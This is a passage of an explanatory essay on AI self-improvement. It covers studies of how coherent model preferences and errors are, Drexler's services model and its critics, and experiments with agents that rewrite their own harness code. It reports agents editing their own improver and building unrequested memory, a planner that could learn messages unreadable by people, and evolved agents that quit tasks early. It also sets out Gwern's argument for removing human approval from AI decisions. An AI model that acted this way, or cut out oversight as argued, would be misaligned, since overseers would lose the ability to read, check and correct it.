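Part of the trend arises because some weaker models strongly favour whichever option comes first, or whichever comes second. If the order is randomised, a model that always picked the first option would produce as many cycles as one that chose at random. On GDPval, Llama 3.3 70B favoured the first option by odds of about 257 to 1. When Wang and colleagues left out the most biased models, the Quora correlation weakened to −0.60. The GDPval correlation became −0.25, which is not statistically significant with 13 models.

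Wang and colleagues prefer the full results because a model with circular choices is incoherent whatever the cause. That is reasonable for someone who has to rely on the model. But the cause matters here, because losing a habit of picking the first option is a much smaller change than acquiring a stable ranking of tasks.

Developers are unlikely to have wanted some of these preferences. Given a choice between a short and a long version of the same task, models picked the short version more often when the task was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. This gap was larger in more capable models. But a consistent preference need not affect how well a model works. Zhou and Ackerman tried to improve models' work by using outcomes the models had ranked highly as incentives, and Wang and colleagues report that the two found no reliable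 effect. An agent that consistently maximised the fitted utility function should have responded to the incentives.

### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Preferences are only one place to look for coherence. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, looked at mistakes. A system that pursues the wrong goal should go wrong in much the same way every time, whereas a muddled system should go wrong differently each time. They gave models the same task at least 30 times and split the error in two:

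Error = Bias² + Variance

Error-incoherence = Variance / (Bias² + Variance)

Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the correct one, and variance is how much the results scatter around that average. Suppose two versions of the coding agent each try to fix the same bug many times. Each attempt scores 1 if it passes a single test and 0 if it fails, so the correct result is 1.

| | Old version | New version |
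|---|---|---|
| Attempts that pass | 20% | 90% |
| Bias² | 0.8² = 0.64 | 0.1² = 0.01 |
| Variance | 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 |
| Error | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Error-incoherence | 20% | 90% |

The new version makes an eighth as many errors and its results vary less, but its error-incoherence is more than four times as high. With a single pass-or-fail test, error-incoherence always equals the pass rate. Over many tests, it can rise or fall as the agent improves. It would drop to zero, for example, if the agent learned to reliably pass every test it used to pass sometimes and kept failing all the others.

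Hägele and colleagues applied the measure to Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, on science questions, software bugs and questions about AI safety. Error-incoherence, the share of error that comes from variance, rose as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder tasks take longer, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same task. Attempts longer than the median had higher error-incoherence than shorter ones, with similar accuracy. But giving models a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4.

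The effect of model size was less uniform. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on MMLU questions of every difficulty. Their remaining errors were more consistent on easy questions but less consistent on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks grew from about 47,000 to 5 million parameters, bias fell faster than variance, meaning that they improved more at identifying the right target than at reaching it reliably. The team wrote on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog that intelligence and error incoherence have "an inconsistent relationship".

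The idea came from an informal survey that co-author Jascha Sohl-Dickstein ran in 2023. Four colleagues listed 60 entities, including animals, famous people, organisations and AI models. Five people then ranked them by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. Entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. But the people ranking coherence disagreed widely with one another, and Sohl-Dickstein acknowledged that clever behaviour may look incoherent to people who don't understand its purpose. He also allowed that a sufficiently intelligent system might examine its own behaviour and make itself more coherent, which is what Omohundro expected.

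Critics of *The Hot Mess of AI* objected first to its definition of error-incoherence. A program that gives the same wrong answer to every question scores zero, while an excellent system with a few scattered errors may score close to 1. A high score therefore shows that a system's remaining errors are not systematic, but not that it lacks a consistent goal. Bias can also come from a lack of skill rather than a wrong goal, which is why the smallest networks in the imitation experiment missed the target.

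Hägele and colleagues have since used the narrower term "error-incoherence" and stressed that it is separate from the amount of error. They still conclude that failures of advanced AI are likely to look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of an unintended goal. Their experiments give little support for that conclusion because, by their own account, the training goals for the tasks were not badly specified, so the models had little occasion to show a consistent wrong goal.

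The second objection is that comparing attempts at the same question removes differences in difficulty but doesn't show that longer reasoning causes errors to be less consistent. On some questions, a short argument may support only one wrong answer, while longer arguments can make several look plausible. The pattern would then come from the question, whichever model answered it. A model may also reason for longer on the attempts where it is unsure. Either explanation would fit both the slight reduction in error-incoherence from a larger reasoning budget and the gains from reasoning on the GPT-5.4 ladders.

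Graham and colleagues reanalysed the raw data from *The Hot Mess of AI* and found that most conventional measures of consistency improved with model size. This doesn't contradict the original numbers, because a larger model, like the new version of the coding agent, can vary less overall while variance makes up a larger share of its remaining error.

They also tried to measure contradiction more directly, with 175 clear questions that either had high stakes or had an obviously good answer. They asked each question 20 times, and another model sorted the answers into incompatible positions. A model that split its answers equally between two positions would have a score, called the effective number of positions, of 2. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged only 1.06. The test detects only glaring contradictions, so a good score can't prove that a model is coherent. But the results suggest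 that some of the inconsistency in other studies comes from vague questions or from choices about which the model has no preference.

### From trained models to self-modifying ones

The measurements show that as models have become more capable, their forced choices have become less circular and a single utility function predicts them better. Some evidence suggests the same holds when models must act on their choices, at least for answering questions. Consistency across graded versions of an outcome has not grown steadily with model size, and whether errors become more consistent depends on the difficulty of the task. Capability is therefore more clearly linked to avoiding money-pump cycles than to having preferences that extend sensibly to new cases, although such preferences would be more useful for predicting what a system will do.

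None of these studies followed a system as it repeatedly modified itself. They compared models that people had trained, and the more capable ones usually had more parameters, more data and more post-training. Developers also select for reliable answers. The trend could therefore come entirely from what developers do, without any tendency in the models to repair their own inconsistencies.

Retraining can reduce consistency. Graham and colleagues tested versions of GPT-4.1 trained further on narrow material, such as insecure code or slanted answers about economics. All the versions contradicted themselves more than the frontier models did, and the worst had more than twice the effective number of positions. When asked 20 times to describe itself, the original GPT-4.1 gave one consistent account, while the version trained on insecure code gave five incompatible ones. Another version, trained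 to answer as Adolf Hitler, was just as likely to name Hitler when the user asked "Who am I?" as when the user asked who it was.

Most of these versions kept their score on a test of school mathematics, so testing ability alone would have missed their loss of consistency. Researchers had built several of them to misbehave, and a self-improving system would presumably choose better training material. But a coding agent that retrained its weights on its hundred practice bugs would also be training on narrow material, and counting the bugs it fixed would not reveal any loss of consistency elsewhere. In the two economics models, mixing ordinary data into the training restored consistency to its original level. A self-improver could do the same if its evaluator checked for the problem.

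## One general system or many specialised ones

Omohundro imagined a single agent that rewrites itself. The engineer Eric Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that a whole technology could improve recursively even if no system within it modified itself. He called this model Comprehensive AI Services. If he is right, self-improvement could produce very general abilities without producing a general mind.

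### Recursive improvement without a self-improver

Drexler noted that AI research consists of loosely connected tasks, such as developing training algorithms, searching for better network architectures, writing benchmarks and designing chips. None of these tasks requires competence at everything. If AI can eventually automate any human task, it can automate these too, so he expected AI to take over AI research piece by piece and speed it up along the way.

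Suppose one program designs chips, a second searches for network architectures, and a third trains networks. A better chip lets the second program try more architectures. The third program trains the best of them to design chips, and the new designer produces an even better chip. This loop is recursive, even though no program has altered itself. The improver *I* was part of the system *s* in the self-editing coding agent, but here it is a separate program, which other programs improve in turn.

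Parts of such a loop already existed in 2018, when Drexler gave a talk also called *Reframing Superintelligence*. He pointed to AI systems that designed some neural networks better than people could. People still had to define the range of designs to search, and he expected the work to need human insight for some time. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol later carried out the post-training of GPT-5.6 Luna, which was also a case of one model working on another.

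Each program in Drexler's model provides a service, meaning it performs a bounded task with bounded resources in a bounded time. His main example is translation. A superb translator might need to know a great deal of history, chemistry and psychology, but it would only turn one text into another. General ability belongs to the whole collection of services, which includes a service that develops new ones when a customer asks for something no existing service can do.

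The collection also needs a way to match requests to services. Drexler suggested representing tasks and services as points in a high-dimensional space, with each service close to the tasks it does well. A request then goes to the nearest service. He cited an algorithm that could find 100 close neighbours among more than ten million points within milliseconds. If no service is close enough, the request goes to a development service, which is slower and uses more resources the first time.

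Sharing knowledge doesn't require a single agent either. Self-driving cars can send their records to a central developer, who trains the next version on the experience of the whole fleet. A thousand cars collect a thousand hours of driving in one hour, and when one makes a new kind of mistake, the developer can correct it in all of them. The cars remain separate, and none modifies itself.

### What keeps the parts separate

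Suppose again that the coding agent has split into a planner, a debugger and a reviewer. Its developers can test the debugger alone, on bugs with known fixes, and replace it with a better one without changing the other two. The reviewer is also more useful if it doesn't share the debugger's blind spots. Drexler made the same point about engineering in general, which relies on competing proposals, independent reviews and deliberate attempts to break a design. All of these work better when the contributors differ.

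Separate parts also avoid interference. Training a network on a new skill changes weights that its other skills may depend on, and the versions of GPT-4.1 that researchers trained on narrow material became less consistent on unrelated questions. Retraining a separate debugger doesn't change the planner's weights. Even similar tasks can be awkward to combine. Drexler described how DeepMind trained agents on several Atari games. A point meant something different in each game, so the researchers couldn't simply add up the scores and had to keep adjusting them during training.

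A specialist may also learn from better examples. A driving system trained only on roads will rarely see a child chase a ball, which happens often in playgrounds. Drexler would therefore give the car a separate component that predicts how people behave, trained in many settings and available to other systems. This is a kind of transfer, since those systems use a skill the component learned elsewhere.

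In his 2018 talk, Drexler doubted that training one system on everything was a coherent idea. He asked what reward could cover organic chemistry, ancient Greek and tennis-playing robots, and why anyone would think of them as one task. Language models have since provided a partial answer. Predicting the next word is a single task, and it teaches a model both chemistry and Greek because people have written about both.

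### What pulls the parts together

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah drew the opposite lesson from the history of deep learning. The economist Robin Hanson quotes him in *How Lumpy AI Services?* (Overcoming Bias, 2019). Shah observed that systems trained end to end had overtaken structured ones in computer vision and language, and that the same seemed to be happening in robotics. He expected AI services to come first, because structured systems need less computing power, but thought a single general agent would then outperform them at most tasks.

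End-to-end training scores a system only on its final result. The coding agent's developers would count the bugs fixed and adjust the planner, debugger and reviewer together, without scoring the planner on how sensible its plans looked. The planner might then learn to send whatever messages helped the debugger most, even if no person could read them. The agent would probably fix more bugs, but its developers could no longer test the planner alone, and a new debugger couldn't interpret the planner's messages. In practice, the three parts would have become one system, even if a diagram still showed them separately.

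Shah later argued more precisely that, for any task, an end-to-end system outperforms a structured one above some level of data, computing power and model size, and that this level is higher for harder tasks. At any given time, structured systems would therefore do the hardest tasks, while end-to-end systems took over easier ones. As resources grew, end-to-end systems would take over more tasks, and people would find still harder ones for structured systems. A self-improving technology might go through this cycle faster, but structured systems could still do the hardest tasks. Shah expected the pattern to hold until slightly beyond human-level AI and made no prediction after that. He also granted that structured systems would cope better with situations unlike those in their training.

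Another AI researcher, Richard Ngo, doubted in *Comments on CAIS* (2019) that complex tasks divide neatly. While writing his reply, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, revise it often and draw on wide background knowledge. He couldn't see how one service would understand the ideas while another wrote the reply. He also pointed out that people use largely the same mental faculties for most tasks. If many services need the same faculty, building it once, in a single system, is probably more efficient.

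Ngo objected to giving each module a task that people can specify or understand, rather than to modules as such. He argued that people don't know the best way to divide up thinking, and that training would find better divisions. But the resulting modules, he argued, would no longer be services in Drexler's sense, because if they were, each lobe of the human brain would count as a service too.

Much therefore depends on how closely different skills need to work together. Ten services form 45 possible pairs, and a hundred form 4,950. Separate services will do well if most pairs only exchange short requests, but a single system has the advantage if many pairs need to share a detailed and changing picture of the problem. In his exchange with Shah, Drexler argued that direct links between skills such as organic synthesis and ancient Greek are naturally rare. Shah suspected that they seem rare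 only because human minds are too limited to use them, and neither had a measurement to settle the matter.

Hanson compared the problem to the size of firms. Companies tend to make what needs close coordination with their main decisions and buy what they can easily specify in a contract. Marx and Engels expected one firm to dominate each industry, but most scholars today don't think this would happen even without regulation. Hanson thought critics of Drexler were making a similar mistake about software, where beginners often overestimate how easy it is to build large systems without internal structure. The comparison is imperfect, because merging two firms doesn't usually make the staff of each better at their jobs, whereas training one network on two related skills can improve both.

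### Whether agents beat tools

Drexler's services can include agents, such as self-driving cars, but he expected people to keep the important strategic decisions. The writer Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argued that systems that act for themselves will displace tools that only advise. If a person's approval takes half the time needed for each decision, even an infinitely fast AI can only double the speed. As the rest of the process gets faster, the owner has more to gain by removing the person. Drexler answered that basic AI research needs little human intervention because its results don't directly affect the world, and that human guidance is part of what makes applied services useful.

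Gwern also argued that agents would become more intelligent than tools over time because they can direct their own learning. A system that can choose its actions can also choose which data to study, how long to work on a question, and what settings or architecture to use. For example, an image classifier that has seen 99 dogs and one cat will learn more from another cat than from another dog, so it will learn faster if it can select cat images. However, such choices can also make training harder and more expensive.

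This challenges Drexler's separation of learning from use, but it doesn't show that one agent is better than many. The classifier benefits from well-chosen data, which a separate service could select. Shah made a similar point in Drexler's defence, though he still expected large gains from removing the boundaries between services.

### A few insights or much accumulated content

Before Drexler's report, Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had debated whether intelligence rests mainly on a few architectural insights or on a lot of accumulated content. Yudkowsky argued that a small project that found the right insights might improve itself far beyond everyone else. Hanson argued that a system has to acquire many separate pieces of knowledge and skill that no single discovery can replace.

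The answer affects how broad self-improvement would be. If a few insights matter most, a system that finds one may get better at everything that uses the same architecture, but if knowledge of particular subjects matters most, learning more chemistry will do little for the system's grasp of law.

In 2019, Hanson restated his view that innovation is rarely "lumpy" enough for one small system to leap ahead. He noted that Drexler's argument was about lumpy tasks, which are too large to divide efficiently. Neither kind of lumpiness implies the other. Gradual innovation could still lead to one system if each small advance made it worthwhile to merge two more services. A sudden breakthrough could also improve thousands of specialised services at once and leave them separate.

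Evidence from modern AI seems to favour Yudkowsky on how widely one architecture can apply, and Hanson on where a system's abilities come from and how suddenly they arrive. Gwern documents how one architectural idea, attention, improved translation, image captioning and image recognition. Attention lets a network concentrate on the most relevant parts of its input. But a language model built on attention can do nothing useful until it has trained on an enormous amount of text, which is accumulated content. Progress has also been fairly gradual. DeepMind's index of 92 tests showed no statistically significant change of pace in 2026.

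### What language models changed

The writer Scott Alexander explained Drexler's model with an analogy in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2019). Evolution had to fit running, lifting and fighting into one human body, but engineers could build a car, a crane and a gun. Similarly, Google Translate and the Go-playing program AlphaGo were separate AIs, and there was no reason to combine them. Alexander wondered about problems with few past examples, such as planning a defence against nuclear attack, which people handle with common sense drawn from thousands of subjects. Drexler agreed that such work would need broad knowledge and flexible reasoning, but still called it a service. By that definition, Drexler's model allows for a single network that can reason about almost anything.

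Such networks arrived sooner than the analogy suggested. One language model can now translate, write code and answer medical questions, tasks that Drexler had expected separate systems to do. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, an essay from 2023, argues that his report neglected foundation models, which developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. Its author had the impression from the report that developers would train a new model from scratch for each task in the economy. A commenter on the essay thought that AI was moving towards one huge system that acts as a unified entity, and that ChatGPT was already more unified than Drexler's writing had implied.

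Drexler reassessed his report the same year. He had argued that putting every ability inside one agent would add complexity without any benefit. He conceded that language models had considerably weakened this argument, though not decisively, and that general agents might be easier to build than he had thought. But he maintained that AI was still developing as a collection of services, because developers use further training and prompts to fit general models to particular jobs. A model that can already handle Python and English may need only a prompt to work as a debugger, so general ability can make specialisation easier. According to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 441*, Drexler's more recent work still treats AI as an ecology instead of a single system.

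### Integration in the model and in the larger system

Both Drexler and his critics can point to language models because a model and the system built around it can be integrated to different degrees:

| | One agent | Several agents |
|---|---|---|
| One general model | A chatbot that answers all kinds of questions | A planner, debugger and reviewer that all run on the same model |
| Several specialised models | A self-driving car with separate networks for vision and planning | Separate translation, coding and chip-design services |

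The top right-hand cell has become important in AI research. Anthropic's project on weak supervision used a group of Claude agents, and in its test of research judgement, one Claude rated another's suggestions. Agents running on the same model share general knowledge, and a better model improves all of them at once. But each agent sees only its own instructions and messages, so the group still has to coordinate. The agents are also likely to share blind spots, which would make them less independent than the separate reviewers Drexler wanted.

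Specialisation can occur inside a model too. In a mixture-of-experts network, a small component sends each input to a few of many subnetworks. Drexler cited evidence that this can increase a model's capacity 100- to 1,000-fold with little extra computation. Developers may train and release such a network as one model, although most of its subnetworks are inactive for any one input.

The part that coordinates the specialised systems may also need to be general. Ngo argued that combining modules to do new tasks would require a broad understanding of the world, and perhaps the ability to carry out long plans. A planner that could direct any group of specialists would come close to being a general agent. He expected Drexler to answer that the planner could also be made of bounded services, but that depends on how well complex tasks can be divided.

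Sharing one set of weights does not make a model equally good at everything. But models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on others, which helps explain why Wang and colleagues could compare models on a single index of general capability. This may be because different skills draw on a shared ability, but the same correlation would appear if the skills were entirely separate and the developers with the most money paid for more training in all of them. A more direct test would be to improve one skill in a single model and see whether the others improve too.

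Anthropic's tests suggest that one model's abilities can be uneven. Claude Mythos Preview far outdid skilled people at speeding up training code, but Claude models seldom improved on researchers' best choices of research direction. The second test was hard because it used only moments at which people had done especially well. Code speedups can also be scored exactly and almost at once, unlike choices of research direction. A self-improving system that keeps whatever raises its score could therefore become more uneven, even if all its skills share one network.

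## What self-modifying agents have become in experiments

Since 2025, several research groups have let agents rewrite their own code for dozens of rounds and measured the results. In most of these experiments, the agent edits only its harness, and the language model inside it stays the same.

### An archive of coding agents

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) described the best-known of these systems in *Darwin Gödel Machine*. A Gödel machine is a theoretical program that changes itself only after proving that the change will help. Nobody can supply such proofs for real agents, so the Darwin version tests each change instead. It also keeps an archive of earlier agents, because one that scores poorly may contain a feature that becomes useful later.

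The first agent was deliberately simple. It consisted of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a tool for running commands, and a tool for viewing and editing files. Each round then has four steps:

1. The system picks a parent from the archive. High scores make an agent more likely to become a parent, and each child it already has makes it less likely.
2. A separate reasoning model reads the parent's log of a task it failed and proposes a general improvement to the agent.
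3. The parent writes this improvement into its own code, which produces a child.
4. The system tests the child on ten programming tasks, and on about 50 more if it does well enough. A child that runs and can still edit code enters the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent.

He (2026), in *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?*, gives the rule for the first step. An agent with score *s* and *c* children has the weight

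σ(10(*s* − 0.5)) / (1 + *c*)

where σ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 when its input is zero. An agent that solves half its tasks and has nine children has a weight of 0.05. One that solves a fifth of its tasks and has no children has almost the same weight, so the search keeps returning to weak agents that it has barely explored.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of tasks on SWE-bench, a set of real bugs in Python projects, up from 20%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, a separate run went from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had given themselves a more precise editing tool and had begun to make several attempts at a task and have another model choose the best one. Without the archive, when each working child replaced its parent, the best score in 80 rounds was only 23%.

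The improvements also worked with other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original harness solved 19.0% of SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one solved 59.5%. They carried over between benchmarks too, though both benchmarks test programming. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, twice the original agent's score, while the agent evolved on Polyglot raised the SWE-bench score only from 20.0% to 24.5%.

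### Why the scores rose

In the system's public logs, He found little sign that the agents studied their failures and fixed them. The system usually picks a failed task at random to prompt an edit. If edits responded to the failures that prompted them, they should repair those failures more often than the agent's other failures. Of the 145 edits He could check, 12 repaired the failure that had prompted them, compared with about 16 expected by chance.

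The reasoning model was told to propose general improvements, so a good edit need not fix the failed task that prompted it. But most edits were not clear improvements by other measures either. On SWE-bench, a typical edit fixed about seven of 58 tasks and broke about six. In a simulation of the run using edits whose average effect was zero, the best agent reached a median score of 51%, almost exactly what the real system achieved. Selection among undirected edits could therefore explain the whole rise in score, although the simulation can't rule out other explanations.

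Self-editing had one clear advantage. When agents edited themselves, 49% of attempts on SWE-bench produced a working agent, against 33% when the original agent did all the editing. On Polyglot the figures were 75% and 23%. Yet He found no sign that better agents made better edits. Recursion gave the system more candidates, and it chose among them using tests and rules that people had written.

### An improver that can edit itself

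The Darwin Gödel Machine practises programming, and it relies on the same skill to edit itself. An agent that practised writing poetry wouldn't get better at changing its own code. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried to remove this limit. A hyperagent is one program that contains a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which can rewrite the task agent and itself. The meta agent's starting instruction is to modify any part of the code.

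| Part of the system | Darwin Gödel Machine | Hyperagents |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts, tools, memory and workflow | Editable | Editable |
| Procedure for proposing changes | Fixed | Editable |
| Archive and choice of parents | Fixed | Fixed in the main experiments |
| Tasks and scoring | Fixed | Fixed |
| Language model | Fixed | Fixed |

The rest of the loop is much the same. Zhang and colleagues ran each experiment five times and reported the median score of the best agent on held-out tasks.

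In paper review, the agent reads a machine-learning paper and predicts whether a conference accepted it. Its score rose from 0 to 0.710, above the 0.630 scored by an existing human-designed agent. The researchers attribute the starting score to the agent's failure to answer in the required format. Figures in one agent's notes imply that conferences had accepted about half of the papers, so guessing in the right format would have scored around 0.5. Only about 0.2 of the gain clearly reflects skill at predicting decisions, and the language model may have had some of that skill from the start.

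The robot experiment is a better test of transfer. Agents practised writing reward functions, the scoring rules that guide a robot's training, to make a simulated four-legged robot walk forward. The held-out task was to make the robot raise its body as high as possible, which requires jumping. The median score on this task rose from 0.060 to 0.372, slightly above the 0.348 achieved by a reward function that directly rewards height. The coding score on the full Polyglot benchmark rose from 0.084 to 0.267, similar to the Darwin Gödel Machine's gain.

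Being able to edit the improver seemed to matter. When the researchers kept the improver in its starting form, the agents scored 0 on paper review and 0.213 on robots. But people could do much of the same work. When the team rewrote the Darwin Gödel Machine's fixed instructions by hand for paper review and robots, it scored 0.590 and 0.348, not significantly lower than Hyperagents.

Paper review and robot design took place in the same runs, so one program had to get better at both. For reviewing, it developed checklists and decision rules applied in several stages, while for robot design it compiled a reference list of valid variables and sensible reward sizes. The two skills were largely separate, and the parts they shared were mostly in the improver.

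### Moving an improver to a new subject

Zhang and colleagues wanted to know whether the improver itself had become better, or only the task agents it produced. They measured this with a score called imp@50. They hold an improver fixed and let it produce up to 50 new task agents from a given starting agent. Then

imp@50 = test score of the best new task agent − test score of the starting one

where "best" means the one with the highest score on a separate validation set. The subject was new to all the agents, who had to mark solutions to Olympiad-level mathematics problems and match the grades of human experts. The team took improvers and task agents from the earlier runs on papers and robots, and tried them together and separately:

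| Transferred from earlier runs | imp@50 on mathematics grading |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.000 |
| Task agent only | 0.100 |
| Improver only | 0.620 |
| Both | 0.630 |

The improver therefore accounts for nearly all of the benefit. This is the strongest evidence so far that a system can learn something general about how to improve, because reviewing papers and training robots do not teach an agent to grade proofs.

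Part of the gain came from fixing a formatting problem, though. The starting agents again scored zero because they got the format wrong, and the original improver usually failed to fix this in 50 rounds. Hyperagents that started from scratch, with 200 rounds and an improver they could edit, reached 0.610. Those that started with transferred agents reached 0.640, which is not a significant difference. The earlier experience seems to have saved time, but there is little sign that it raised the level the agents could eventually reach.

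The transferred improvers contained two structures that nobody had asked for. One was a performance tracker, which recorded every generation's score and calculated whether recent generations were better than earlier ones. The other was a persistent memory, in which the improver kept explanations and plans as well as scores. In one entry, it wrote that version 55 was the most accurate reviewer but rejected too many papers, while version 64 was more balanced, and it proposed combining them. It later wrote that the next change had gone too far and the reviewer was now accepting 94% of papers. The same memory listed the best robot designs.

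Memory and tracking made the system more integrated over time, because later versions could use what earlier ones had learned. Both are also standard practice in research and software development, and the language model's training data presumably covered them, so the loop applied knowledge that was already in the model.

Improving the improver may matter less when it is already competent at the start. In *SelfSearch* (2026), a similar system for coding, keeping the improver unchanged lowered the final SWE-bench score by only 1.7 percentage points with a GPT model and 2.9 with a DeepSeek model. Hyperagents deliberately started with a minimal improver, which had far more room to improve.

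### Gains that come with losses

An agent's average score can hide losses on individual tasks. In *Beneath the Surface* (November 2026), Wang, Wang and colleagues compared evolved agents with their originals task by task. They ran four self-improvement methods, including Hyperagents, on two harnesses and two task sets, which gave sixteen evolved agents. The sets contained 97 banking tasks and 89 computer-terminal tasks. All the agents used GPT-5.4, and each tried every task eight times.

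Eleven of the sixteen became more reliable, meaning that a larger share of their attempts succeeded. But all sixteen lost some tasks that the original agent had solved at least once, while gaining others. In one banking run, Hyperagents raised the success rate from 27.4% to 32.6%, gaining 13 tasks and losing 10.

Some of this turnover must be luck. An agent that succeeds at a task one time in ten has a 57% chance of solving it at least once in eight attempts, so the same agent could appear to gain or lose the task if the researchers ran the test again. However, when Wang and colleagues read the records of 22 cases with large changes, they found differences in behaviour. Some agents had started to preserve files they would need later, for example, and others had begun to stop before finishing the work.

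The team also separated the edits in eight of the evolved agents into two groups and tested each group on its own. These are the success rates for two of the Hyperagents runs:

| | Original | First group of edits | Second group of edits | Complete evolved agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking tasks | 27.4% | 34.4% | 32.0% | 32.6% |
| Terminal tasks | 69.9% | 69.1% | 68.0% | 72.6% |

On the banking tasks, each group helped on its own, but together they did worse than the first group alone. On the terminal tasks, each group did slight harm on its own, yet the complete agent was better than the original. Differences of a point or two may be noise, but the effects clearly don't simply add up. A self-improver that judges its edits one at a time could therefore reject an edit that helps only in combination with another, or accept two edits that interfere with each other.

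Edits can interfere by changing a part that many tasks share. In a separate experiment, He had a small model, Qwen3-4B, revise its own instruction sheet after seeing a question it had got wrong. The revised sheets fixed 28% of the model's earlier errors on average, but broke 31% of its correct answers, and the overall score fell by 19 points. Much of the damage came from one line, which set the length and format of every answer. Most revisions rewrote it while trying to fix something else. In a second experiment, which locked that line and changed several other details, the revisions broke only 5 to 7% of correct answers.

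Shared parts also let an improvement spread. If the coding agent's planner, debugger and reviewer all use one instruction sheet, a new instruction can help or harm all three. Giving each its own sheet would stop bad instructions from spreading, but it would stop good ones too. Drexler's separate services involve the same trade-off on a much larger scale.

Researchers have begun to design selection rules that protect old skills. In *DarwinX*, Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2026) admit a new version only if its total gain across tasks is positive and its total losses stay below a set limit. They also keep specialists that solve tasks no other version can, and try to merge them. They keep a merged agent only if it solves every task that any of its parents solved. The evolved agent solved 68.3% of 41 terminal tasks that were not used in the search, up 7.3 points. A loop can thus combine separate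 skills in one agent, but here it did so because people had made that a condition of selection.

### From one game to another

*SelfImprove-Bench* tests how far from the original practice the gains extend. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) let three methods, again including Hyperagents, improve themselves on six text-based games, which gave 18 pairings of method and game. They grouped the games by whether they mainly require exploration, reasoning or planning, and then tested the agents on tasks progressively less like the ones they had practised on:

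| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| The same game instances again | 10 of 18 improved, 8 fell |
| New instances of the same difficulty | 16 of 18 improved |
| Harder instances | 14 of 18 improved |
| Another game requiring the same main ability | 9 of 18 improved, 7 fell |
| A game requiring a different main ability | 5 of 8 directions improved (Hyperagents only) |

The drop in the first row is odd, since agents that improved on new instances might be expected to do at least as well on old ones. Most of these drops were small, and the comparison came partway through the process. But they fit the losses in *Beneath the Surface*, because an agent can adopt a habit that helps on average and still fail an instance it used to handle better.

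The last two rows are the most informative about general ability. Improvement there was common but far from dependable. Sweepmine and Hero are both reasoning games, and all three methods did better at Sweepmine after practising on Hero but worse at Hero after practising on Sweepmine. If practice on either game had strengthened one general reasoning ability, both games should have shown some gain. The agents more likely learned particular habits, some of which were useful elsewhere, occasionally very useful. For example, a Hyperagents run that had practised on the game Combat scored 1.191 on another game, Farm, slightly higher than the run that had practised on Farm itself.

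Xu and colleagues also examined the agents' 915 edits that were still in place at the end. Of these, 87.9% altered prompts or memory, and the rest altered other parts of the harness. None altered the improver, even though Hyperagents had permission to. In a follow-up on Combat, the researchers applied the Hyperagents method to an existing harness and explicitly allowed the improver to evolve. With a DeepSeek model, the agent's score rose from 0.751 to 1.326. It reached 1.207 with the improver fixed, so about four-fifths of the gain did not depend on recursion.

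The selection rule also affects transfer. In *RRSI*, Xia, Han and colleagues (2026) found that agents evolved by earlier methods kept little of their gain on unfamiliar office tasks, and some ended up worse than the original. Their own system produced broader skills by making narrow edits harder to keep. It limits how many edits a version can combine, rejects edits that refer to particular test tasks, and removes parts that have stopped helping. An agent that evolved on terminal tasks gained 6.0 points on those tasks and 1.8 on SWE-bench, which it had never practised. Its scores on every other held-out benchmark also improved.

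### Three harnesses with the same features

Yampolskiy predicted that self-improving systems would converge on one architecture. There is some evidence that harnesses have converged, though not through self-improvement. *The Empire, Long Divided, Must Unite* (Dai, August 2026) compared the source code of three harnesses whose developers had begun with opposing ideas. LangChain's DeepAgents came with many features built in, Pi was as small as possible, and DeepSeek's DSH made every part a replaceable plug-in.

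DeepAgents has since removed much of its built-in guidance, while Pi has added machinery for recovering from crashes and handling different models. Dai found five features in all three:

- a basic control loop that is small or borrowed from elsewhere
- a record of the session that grows without erasing what came before, though DeepAgents does this only in part
- data files that list the quirks of particular models
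- instructions that the model reads in full only when it needs them
- defined places where developers can attach or replace parts

According to Dai, the similarity arises because all three harnesses have to keep an agent working through long tasks with limited context. The session record also resembles the memory that Hyperagents built for itself, which suggests that both people and agents find such a record useful.

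The evidence is limited, however. The three projects are not independent, since their developers know of one another's work and DSH uses part of Pi's code to communicate with model providers. One person read the code, with AI help, and derived the five features from the first two harnesses before checking them against the third. Most importantly, these are ordinary software projects in which people decided what to keep, so they can show what is useful in a harness but not what a self-modifying agent would choose.

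The last feature of the shared design makes parts easier to separate and replace, so the design doesn't point towards a more unified system either. If self-improving agents did converge on it, they would have similar architectures made of distinct parts, which is closer to Drexler's picture than to a single integrated mind.

### What a frozen model leaves out

In all the self-improvement experiments with results above, the model's weights stayed fixed. The agents could change what the model saw, which tools it used and how many attempts it made, but not its knowledge or most of its dispositions. For example, the Darwin Gödel Machine's improvements also worked with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They could move from one model to another because they were separate from both.

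The results are therefore direct evidence about whether procedures for doing and improving work can accumulate, and whether they transfer. They are much weaker evidence about whether a system that retrained itself would combine its skills into a deeper general ability or develop more consistent preferences, and none of these studies measured coherence.

It is hard to tell whether retraining, the missing part, would help or hurt. It might integrate skills more deeply than a new instruction can, but its side effects are also harder to confine, as the retrained versions of GPT-4.1 suggest.

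In principle, a harness written in a general programming language could include code that trains a new model. Zhang and colleagues left this out of the Darwin Gödel Machine because of the cost and complexity. Even without retraining, one run on SWE-bench took about two weeks.

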